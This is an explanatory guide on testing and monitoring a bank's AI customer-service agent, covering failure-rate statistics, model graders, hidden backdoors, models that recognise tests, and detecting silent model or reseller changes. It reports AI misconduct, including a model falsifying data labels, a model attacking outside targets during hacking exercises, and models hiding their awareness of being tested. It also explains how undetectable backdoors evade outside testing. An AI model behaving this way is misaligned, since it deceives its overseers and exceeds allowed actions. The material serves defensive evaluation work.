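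Testing tools may also lack independence from the model's vendor. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide for developers recommends Promptfoo, an open-source program that generates attacks on a customer's own application. OpenAI also offers large customers a managed testing service. According to Briefly's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, OpenAI has bought Promptfoo. A bank can still use Promptfoo, read its code and add its own attacks. But if the bank's agent runs on an OpenAI model, a clean report from OpenAI's testing service should not be the only evidence, because the same company sells both the model and the test.

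Gray Swan has its own commercial ties. It says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but on its *Latest News* page it describes itself as trusted by every major frontier lab and names Anthropic and OpenAI among its users. Several employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the 2026 competition paper, and those companies' models were among those attacked. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder for attackers to favour particular models. A bank choosing between those companies' models has reason to look at more than one source, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

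A small firm that cannot afford an outside team can have staff from another department spend a day on the scenarios, without the product manager present, and publish the results internally. Public contests are not a substitute, because they mainly test other companies' models in invented settings. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports prizes of $300,000 for attacks on models from leading AI companies, but the contestants will not be testing a small insurer's claims tool.

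### What vendors allow

Vendors want customers to test their applications but not to break the model's safeguards, and adversarial testing can look like either. OpenAI's terms of use forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations" on its services. *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses OpenAI may prohibit, and says the company may revoke access. Yet OpenAI's guide for developers encourages attacks on applications, and asks users of its testing service to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express permission to test.

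Read together, these rules allow most of the refund tests. A tester who falsely claims a supervisor's approval is attacking the bank's own rule about who may authorise a payment. But trying to get weapons instructions out of the same agent is an attack on OpenAI's safeguards, and the tester should get OpenAI's permission first. Prompt injection is harder to classify because resistance to it depends partly on the model OpenAI trained. A bank should ask OpenAI before running thousands of injections, even harmless ones.

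Other developers have allowed for exceptions more explicitly. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy banned bypassing its guardrails to get harmful output "without prior authorization", so a customer could ask for permission. Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy banned circumventing safety filters, but allowed Google to make exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, among others. Neither policy gave a bank an automatic right to test. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. A firm can't assume that its vendor has adopted one, or that an exemption for academic researchers would cover the firm's own staff.

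The customer-service bank buys through a cloud provider, so it may have to follow the provider's rules as well as the developer's. An intermediary's copy of the developer's rules can also be out of date. For example, the data company Databricks has hosted a version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) that took effect that October and that OpenAI has since replaced. The bank needs to know which version its contract refers to, and it should get written permission for the planned tests. It should also run them from a separate account, because a vendor's automated systems can't always distinguish testing from criminal use, and a suspension of the live account would cut off customers mid-conversation.

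## What a finite set of tests can show

Suppose the bank runs 300 test conversations with its customer-service agent and finds no failures. The bank can conclude that the agent probably fails in fewer than about 1% of conversations like the ones in the test. At 10,000 conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 100 failures a day.

### The bound from a clean run

If the agent fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 2%, the bank would see 300 clean tests in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so it can safely rule that rate out. At 0.5% it would see them 22% of the time, so it can't rule that out. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

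p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n once there are more than about 30 tests.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

To show that the agent fails no more than once in 10,000 conversations, the bank needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. At five minutes each, staff would need 2,500 hours to read them. Whether that is worth doing depends on how harmful the failure is. The bank can probably tolerate 100 clumsy apologies a day, but 100 wrong refunds of $200 would cost it $20,000 a day.

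When a run includes failures, as most do, the bank needs an interval with a lower and an upper end. The standard exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, excludes failure rates that would make the observed count surprising. With k failures in n tests, the lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, the lower end is BETA.INV(0.025, k, n−k+1) and the upper end is BETA.INV(0.975, k+1, n−k). For 3 failures in 300 tests, the interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 21 to 289 failures a day.

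The same method works on a vendor's published counts. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test by the safety organisation Apollo Research in which the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The exact interval for that rate is 0.10% to 0.27%. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Apollo found no falsified labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit at 0.015%.

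### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that every test is independent. A test team is more likely to write 30 scenarios and run each one ten times. If the ten runs of a scenario always came out the same way, the bank would in effect have 30 tests, and its upper limit would be 9.5% instead of 1%. Usually the runs are only partly alike. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between them. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 55 independent ones, and the limit is a little over 5%.

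When some runs fail, the bank can use a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole scenarios at random thousands of times to see how much the failure rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method for pairs of comments on scientific papers, redrawing whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. The method doesn't help when no runs fail, because every redraw gives a failure rate of zero. In that case, the cautious choice is to count scenarios rather than runs.

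Independence also fails when the team reuses its tests. Suppose the bank finds three failures, rewrites the system prompt until all 300 cases pass and then reports a clean run. The 1% limit no longer applies, because the team fitted the prompt to those cases. To claim that limit, the team needs to test the revised prompt on new cases.

A bigger problem is that live traffic may differ from the test set. Suppose a tenth of the bank's customers write in Spanish but only 10 of the 300 clean tests were in Spanish. The upper limit for Spanish conversations is then 26%, or about 260 of the 1,000 Spanish conversations the bank handles each day. Small differences in wording can matter too. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when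 its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly put it out of bounds. An evaluator who had tested only the stricter wording would have measured a rate of 0.4% and missed the 12% rate under the other wording.

The best remedy is to draw cases at random from the bank's own recent conversations. Scenarios that testers invent are good for finding faults, but they aren't a random sample, so their failure rate isn't an estimate of how often the model fails with the bank's customers.

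Random sampling doesn't help against an attacker, who searches for an input that makes the agent fail. An agent could handle 99.99% of all possible messages correctly and still lose money every day to one fraudster who has found a message it mishandles. The bank's upper limit applies to accidental failures and has almost no bearing on deliberate attacks.

### Repeated attempts

Even an unskilled attacker can improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, that chance is 14% after 15 attempts and 50% after 69. An agent that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 1%, in which case a fraudster who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

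In Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, Astra had an 8.5% failure rate over 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success, those figures would imply about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. But some scenarios are much weaker than others. Suppose one scenario in ten fails on 10% of attempts and the other nine never fail. The average failure rate over 15 attempts is 7.9%, but an attacker who has found the weak scenario has a 79% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The bank should therefore keep a separate failure rate for each scenario and focus on the worst. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may succeed more often than a constant per-attempt rate would imply.

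### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. Testers normally record whether each message caused a failure. With this method, they estimate the probability that each message will cause one, for example by sending it several hundred times. Most messages will have a probability near zero, and a few will have a noticeably higher one.

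A bank's forecast of failures after launch depends on the few riskiest messages in its tests. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, describes how the largest value in a sample grows as the sample grows. Suppose the worst of 100 customer messages triggers a wrong refund 1% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 3% of the time. If that pattern continues, the worst of a day's 10,000 messages would trigger one about 9% of the time, and the worst of ten days' messages about 27%. The bank would then have good reason to expect wrong refunds soon after launch, even if it had seen very few in testing.

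The forecast fails if future messages differ from past ones, or if the test set is too small to reach the part of the curve where the pattern holds. The paper suggests building the test set from previous usage or a small beta test, and leaves uncertainty estimates to later work. A bank that can see only the agent's replies also has to send each message many times, so the method suits failures that software can detect in the ledger. The method doesn't forecast what a determined attacker will find.

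### When another model does the grading

30,000 conversations are too many to read by hand, so firms often use a second language model to grade them. The grader also makes mistakes, and when real failures are rare, its false alarms can outnumber them.

Two numbers describe a grader. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of good conversations that it passes. If p is the true failure rate, the grader flags a share q of all conversations, where q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p). Solving for p gives the correction:

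p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language models, with a confidence interval that also allows for uncertainty about the grader.

Suppose the bank's grader flags 5% of conversations for a misquoted fee, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected rate of misquoted fees is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3%. In a day's 10,000 conversations, about 230 would contain a misquoted fee, and the grader would catch about 207 of them. It would also flag about 293 of the other 9,770, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

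The correction is very sensitive to specificity. If the true figure were 0.96, the corrected rate would fall to 1.2%, and at 0.95 it would be zero. To estimate specificity, the bank needs a large set of conversations that people have also graded. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.4 correctly passed 91 of 94 cases, a specificity of 0.968. The exact confidence interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.99, far too wide for measuring a 2% failure rate. The formula also gives a negative result when the grader flags fewer cases than its false alarms alone should produce, and the paper sets that result to zero. For the bank's grader, this happens when it flags fewer than 3% of conversations. The bank can then conclude only that failures are too rare for this grader to measure.

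A more practical approach is to have staff check every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest. With 500 flags a day, staff would find the 207 real errors among them. If they also checked 300 unflagged conversations and found nothing wrong, up to about 1% of the 9,500 unflagged conversations could still contain errors the grader had missed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a comparison of two models can mislead if it uses one set of hand-graded cases for both and the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose two versions of the agent each misquote 2.3% of fees, but the grader's specificity is 0.97 for the old version and 0.95 for the new one, perhaps because the new one writes longer answers. If the bank uses 0.97 for both, the new version will appear to misquote 4.5%.

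Graders may also favour models like themselves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own writing better than chance, and that the better a model was at this, the more it preferred its own work. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. If the bank's agent and its grader misread the same clause in the fee schedule in the same way, the grader will pass the error.

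The effect doesn't appear in every task. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. The models' verdicts on their own family differed little from their verdicts on others, but all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. A grader from another developer is a sensible precaution against favouritism. It may still be biased towards one model's style, so the bank should hand-grade a sample from each model it compares.

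### The argument that outside testing is not enough

More tests narrow the interval and better grading corrects it, but some critics think that testing from outside has limits that no amount of testing can remove. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can examine and retrain the model itself. They argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This objection applies to the 3/n rule, which assumes that future conversations will resemble the tests.

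White-box access provides a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Without white-box access, the auditor can only collect examples of this, but an auditor who can see the model's internal activity can check whether the user's politics are detectable there. If they aren't, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to suit them. White-box access also lets an auditor calculate which changes to an input will make the model more likely to fail, and so find attacks that look like gibberish and that no human tester would think of. Retraining the model on a few examples can reveal harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

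When Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. It mainly argues that black-box results are concrete evidence about the system, because the auditor observes the behaviour that users will get. Black-box methods also work on any model and carry less risk of leaking the developer's secrets.

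White-box methods are also immature. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet scaled up a thorough analysis of a model's internal workings. A bank that received a frontier model's weights today could not calculate from them how often the model would misquote a fee, so it would still have to run the test conversations.

For the customer-service bank, the criticism applies only to the layers outside its system boundary. The bank can't separate the model from the cloud provider's filter, so when an attack fails, it may not know which one stopped the attack. If the provider later loosens the filter, an attack that used to fail might succeed. The bank also can't rule out rare failures in the model that its testers never triggered.

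### Hidden triggers

In the extreme case, someone has hidden the failure on purpose. A backdoor is a secret rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that a dishonest developer could add one that no practical amount of outside testing would find.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor based on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The developer adds a signature check to an ordinary model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the developer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. To see any difference, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature. Online banking relies on such forgery being infeasible, so even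 a billion extra tests would not help. For certain simple types of model, the paper also shows how to tamper with the random numbers used in training so that the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester with white-box access to the full weights and training data.

The proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and it shows only that such a backdoor is possible. It is not evidence that the bank's vendor has planted one. A backdoor is more likely to come from an outsider who slips doctored examples into the public text that developers train on. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only choose how poisoned examples are labelled can't get the protection of a secret key. If a model can learn the trigger rule from a set of examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training,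 and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof.

But Kaneko's defender needs the model's weights and a good sample of inputs that trigger the backdoor. The bank has neither, though the developer or an auditor with deep access might have both. The result also doesn't cover an insider who edits the weights directly or interferes with the randomness of training, which is how Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors work.

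### Models that recognise tests

A model that can recognise a test can behave differently during it, even without a secret trigger. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to judge which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from evaluations and which came from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random evaluation record as more likely to be a test than a random record from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed developer did best in its family. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, though several newer models have since replaced it.

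The researchers asked each model directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The real conversations they used came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Models do sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be being tested. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Those rates include the 17 failures in 10,000 runs. The interval around that rate is narrow, but the rate may hold only when Astra suspects a test.

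A model's written reasoning may not show whether it suspects a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, and that researchers found out only by examining the model's internal activity. In June, Anthropic said that the later Mythos 5 had significant awareness of tests and didn't always put it into words. A bank that sees only the agent's replies and tool calls has even less evidence of what the model suspected.

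It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The bank should treat test awareness as a reason to be cautious about good results, not as proof that its agent is pretending.

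Realistic tests reduce test awareness but don't eliminate it. When OpenAI had Astra continue more than 54,000 real coding tasks in simulation, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. That is far below Apollo's figures but well above the original work's 0.76%, which came from a mix of models.

As a simpler check, which works whether or not the agent recognises tests, bank staff can grade a random sample of live conversations by the same rules as the tests. If the agent misquotes fees in 0.3% of tests and 2% of live conversations, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, the tests don't represent real use. The cause might be test awareness, unusual customers or an outdated fee schedule, but in every case the bank should use the live error rate.

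### Which conclusions remain sound

A failure is strong evidence no matter how the tests were sampled. If the agent pays even one refund that the bank doesn't owe, the bank knows this can happen, and doubts about independence or hidden triggers don't weaken that conclusion.

The bank can also make a limited claim about ordinary errors. Suppose staff grade 3,000 conversations drawn at random from November's traffic and find four misquoted fees. The exact interval for the error rate is 0.04% to 0.34%, so the bank can report that the agent was probably misquoting between 4 and 34 fees a day. The claim applies only to that month's customers and that version of the model, prompt and fee schedule, and it assumes the staff graded correctly.

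For deliberate attacks, the bank should report the testers' effort rather than a failure rate. It could accurately and usefully report that "two testers spent ten days on 14 techniques and got no money out." Saying "the agent resists 99% of attacks" would imply knowledge of future attackers that nobody has. A daily ceiling on refunds, enforced in ordinary code, limits the loss even from attacks the testers didn't think of, including a backdoor. The ceiling doesn't affect what the agent tells customers, so the bank has to keep sampling live conversations for misquoted fees as long as the agent is in use.

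## Detecting that the model behind the interface has changed

If the vendor changes the model in December, the bank's November estimate of 4 to 34 misquoted fees a day may no longer hold. The bank has to infer such a change from the model's answers. It can rerun a fixed set of its own tasks to see whether the results got worse, and run a statistical test to see whether the model's outputs have changed at all.

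### How behaviour changes under the same name

Some model names always point to the latest version, so a bank that uses one can get a new model overnight without changing anything. The bank can instead use a snapshot, a version that the vendor says will stay fixed. A snapshot's name often, but not always, contains a date. *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial guide from AI API Radar, describes the undated name "claude-fable-5" as a snapshot. The bank should run its customer-service agent on a snapshot and confirm in the vendor's documentation that the name refers to one.

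Even a customer who requests a model by a name with a version number can be served a different one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a case at Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It announced the change in its public changelog, but a customer who had not read it would have had little reason to suspect the switch.

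The vendor can also change everything around a snapshot's weights, including the safeguards. Claude Fable 5, like Fable 5.2, has safeguards that can block a request. According to Anthropic's documentation, a customer using the API (programming interface) then gets a normal response marked as a refusal. Monitoring software that only counts error codes will miss these refusals. The customer can set up a retry on another model, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains how to automate this, with the weaker Opus 4.8 answering in Fable's place.

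That automatic retry works only on Anthropic's own API, not through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a guide to its testing software. A bank that buys Fable 5 from one of those three would have to write its own retry, or its customers would get no answer. If it retries, it should log which model produced each reply. The bill is a second check, because Anthropic charges for a fallback answer at the rate of the model that wrote it, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

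Customers could not see all of Fable 5's safeguards at first. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would start showing customers when it had flagged a request about developing frontier language models and passed it to Opus 4.8 (reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). A bank is unlikely to send many such requests, but before this change it could not have told from the response that a safeguard had affected the answer.

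Faults in the serving system can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August, and the share rose after a routine change on 29 August, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Customers who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes made the system exclude the most probable next word.

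The rates depended heavily on where the customer bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. A bank that bought through a cloud provider would have been less affected than one that bought directly, though it could not have known that at the time.

Hidden instructions and default settings can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the company's coding product. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, a bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt had told the model to keep its replies short. That line lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, and Anthropic removed it after four days. The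 API was unaffected, so the changes would have reached a firm that bought the finished product but not a bank that writes its own system prompt. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the other. The bank should set every option explicitly, including the reasoning effort, so that a new default can't change its agent.

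A provider can also compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A customer cannot directly verify such a statement from any vendor.

### A regression set from the bank's own work

A regression set is a fixed collection of tasks with known answers that a firm reruns to see whether performance has slipped. The bank's 500 fee questions are a good start. The bank should add refund requests, disputed card payments that the agent must pass to staff, and conversations in Spanish, and run the whole set in the test copy with production settings. The fee schedule in that copy has to stay frozen, or a fee change at the bank would look like an error by the model.

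Comparing the runs question by question is more sensitive than comparing the totals. Suppose the agent answered 490 of the 500 questions correctly at launch and 478 this week, and that 15 answers went from right to wrong while 3 went from wrong to right. If nothing had changed, each of those 18 flips would have been equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would then occur about 0.8% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. Comparing only the totals would give about 3%, which is weaker evidence.

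If the team tuned the system prompt on the test questions, the launch score is too high. The bank should therefore finish the prompt first, then rerun the questions to get its baseline. It should also send the questions straight to the model with a frozen copy of the prompt. If the full system's score falls but the score from this direct test doesn't, the cause is probably the bank's own software.

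Regression sets miss many faults, though. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the 2025 faults, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its tests initially failed to reproduce the 2026 problems. Faults that affect few requests are especially hard to detect. At Bedrock's peak misrouting rate of 0.18%, a run of 500 questions would have had a 59% chance of including at least one misrouted request, and a single odd answer would not be enough to establish a fault.

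### Testing whether the outputs have shifted

A statistical test doesn't need right answers. The bank collects a sample of outputs at launch and another one later, and asks whether both could have come from the same source. If P is the probability distribution of outputs at launch and Q is the distribution now, the test chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: P = Q (nothing has changed)

H₁: P ≠ Q (something has changed)

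A test can raise a false alarm, reporting a change when the model is the same, or it can miss a real change. For a given number of samples, reducing one kind of error increases the other. The 5% false-alarm rate that researchers often use is too high for frequent monitoring. A daily test would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. If the bank sets the rate at 1% and acts only when a second, independent sample confirms the first, the combined rate falls to 0.01%, or one false alarm in about 27 years of daily testing. Requiring confirmation also increases misses, since a test that catches 90% of changes on one sample catches only 81% when both samples must show the change.

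Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the problem in this form. Their method compares whole passages of text. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word), and then calculates

distance = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples)

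If old answers match each other at 40% of positions, new answers match each other at 42%, and old and new answers match at only 35%, the distance is 0.40 + 0.42 − (2 × 0.35) = 0.12. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates it each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 0.12, the test reports a change.

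With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the method had a median detection rate of 77.4% across changes such as compression and hidden watermarks. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 differed from the original, which they could run themselves because Meta had published the weights. A firm testing a closed model has to compare new answers with an earlier sample from the same service.

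A tester needs far fewer samples if the service reports probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate token before picking one, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Suppose a model's probability of starting its reply with "Yes" falls from 60% to 57%. A tester who sees only the replies would need more than 4,000 from before the change and as many from after it to detect the drop reliably, but the reported log-probability would move from −0.51 to −0.56 in every response.

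In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) turned this into a monitor. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities. These fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because of other customers' requests on the same machine and differences between machines. So they repeat the request, average each token's log-probability, and use the shuffling procedure to judge whether the averages have changed. In trials on small open-weight models, the method often detected a single step of extra training. Hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

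The researchers then monitored 189 live services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, including one on xAI's Grok 4 and one on GPT-4o sold through Microsoft's Azure. They found none on the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself. Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A developer's service may therefore have changed even if the developer has never published an account like Anthropic's.

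The main drawback is access. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities at all.

### B3IT and near-ties

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues designed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) for services that return only text. It relies on inputs for which the model's two leading candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. The bank would use it as follows:

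1. Send a large number of very short inputs, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Temperature is the setting that controls randomness, and at zero the model should always choose its top candidate.
2. Keep five inputs that produced more than one first token. A perfect tie gives at least two different tokens in three tries 75% of the time.
3. Send each of the five inputs 50 times and record how often each token appears. This is the reference.
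4. Later, send each input three more times at the same temperature.
5. Compare the frequencies. If an input gave "A" 26 times and "B" 24 times at first, and gives "A" three times out of three now, the share of "A" has moved from 52% to 100%, a gap of 0.48. Average the gaps over the five inputs and raise an alarm if the average is too large.

When the temperature is low, near-ties between tokens are sensitive to small changes in the model. A model gives each candidate token a score and divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. If two scores differ by d, the leading token is e^(d/T) times as likely as the other. Suppose a tiny change to the model separates two tied scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities move from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, which nobody would notice. At 0.001, the leading token becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely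 as the other, so the model almost always chooses it over the other.

The same reasoning shows why ordinary inputs, where one token is clearly ahead, are useless for this purpose. For two tokens, the paper's measure of the evidence in each sample reduces to p(1 − p)(d/T)², where p is the probability of the leading token, d is the change in the gap between their scores, and T is the temperature. At a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the evidence grows without limit as T falls. When one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero much faster than 1/T² grows, so the evidence disappears. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but they do occur in practice because computers round the scores, and small fluctuations in the serving system can also tip a close decision either way.

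Averaging over several inputs reduces false alarms. If two tokens are exactly tied and the model is unchanged, three new samples will all show the same token a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening by chance on all five inputs is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

In laboratory tests on nine small open-weight models, B3IT scored 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Hourly monitoring with it would cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also needed only text, a version of Model Equality Testing run at zero temperature, scored 0.88 and would cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much.

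The researchers also looked for near-ties on 131 commercial services, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the services. This showed that near-ties are common, but not that B3IT detects changes on all those services. The trial left out services that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive frontier models. In a separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, the Mistral redirect.

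B3IT failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token the model produced. It failed on others because the search found no near-ties. In the candidate list for the 23-day trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had near-ties when Anthropic served it, but the search found none in almost 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock. A bank that buys through a cloud provider therefore has to test B3IT on the service it uses before relying on it. Near-ties also rarely carry over from one model to another, so the bank needs to find new ones after every upgrade.

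If B3IT doesn't work, the bank can test the agent's decisions instead. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often an agent chooses each tool when given the same prompts. Suppose the bank runs one ambiguous complaint 100 times at launch, and the agent pays a refund in 30 runs, calls for a member of staff in 50 and asks a question in 20. A month later the counts are 45, 40 and 15. Even if the agent hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large between 5% and 10% of the time. With the same proportions from 300 runs in each period, that figure would fall below 0.1%. The test costs more than B3IT, but it can detect a rise in refunds, which the bank cares about directly.

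### Checking a reseller

A reseller may also bill a firm for an expensive model but send some of its requests to a cheaper one. B3IT is too sensitive to test for this because it reacts to any change, and an honest reseller may run the right model on different hardware or with a different default prompt. Two methods from 2026 are designed to ignore such differences.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. They fall between the height of Everest, which every good model gives correctly, and the height of an obscure hill, which none gives reliably. On these questions, one model keeps repeating the same number, often a wrong one, while other models give different numbers. The tester uses the developer's official service to find a few hundred such questions, then asks them again there to measure how often the genuine model's answers change. The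 tester then puts the same questions to the reseller's service.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with its own earlier answers on 1.3% of 224 questions. To allow for the small sample, Fang and colleagues use the 99% upper confidence limit on that rate, about 4.4%. One reseller's version passed because it disagreed on 5.4% of the questions, which chance could easily explain. Another reseller's version failed, with 13.4% disagreement.

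*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest reseller's settings make all the replies somewhat more or less surprising, whereas a substitute model produces a few replies that stand out. The method adjusts for the overall shift by fitting one temperature to the whole batch, then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. It reports a substitution if the count exceeds what the claimed model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

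| | KBF | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | Access to the developer's official service | The claimed model's weights |
| False alarms in the main tests | None in 16 trials | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest services |
| Full substitution | Caught all 155 cases | Not the main target |
| Partial substitution | Needs 15–55% of requests to go to the substitute for 95% detection | With 200 requests, catches a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |
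| Cost per audit | $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, after setup | Under $0.16, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor |
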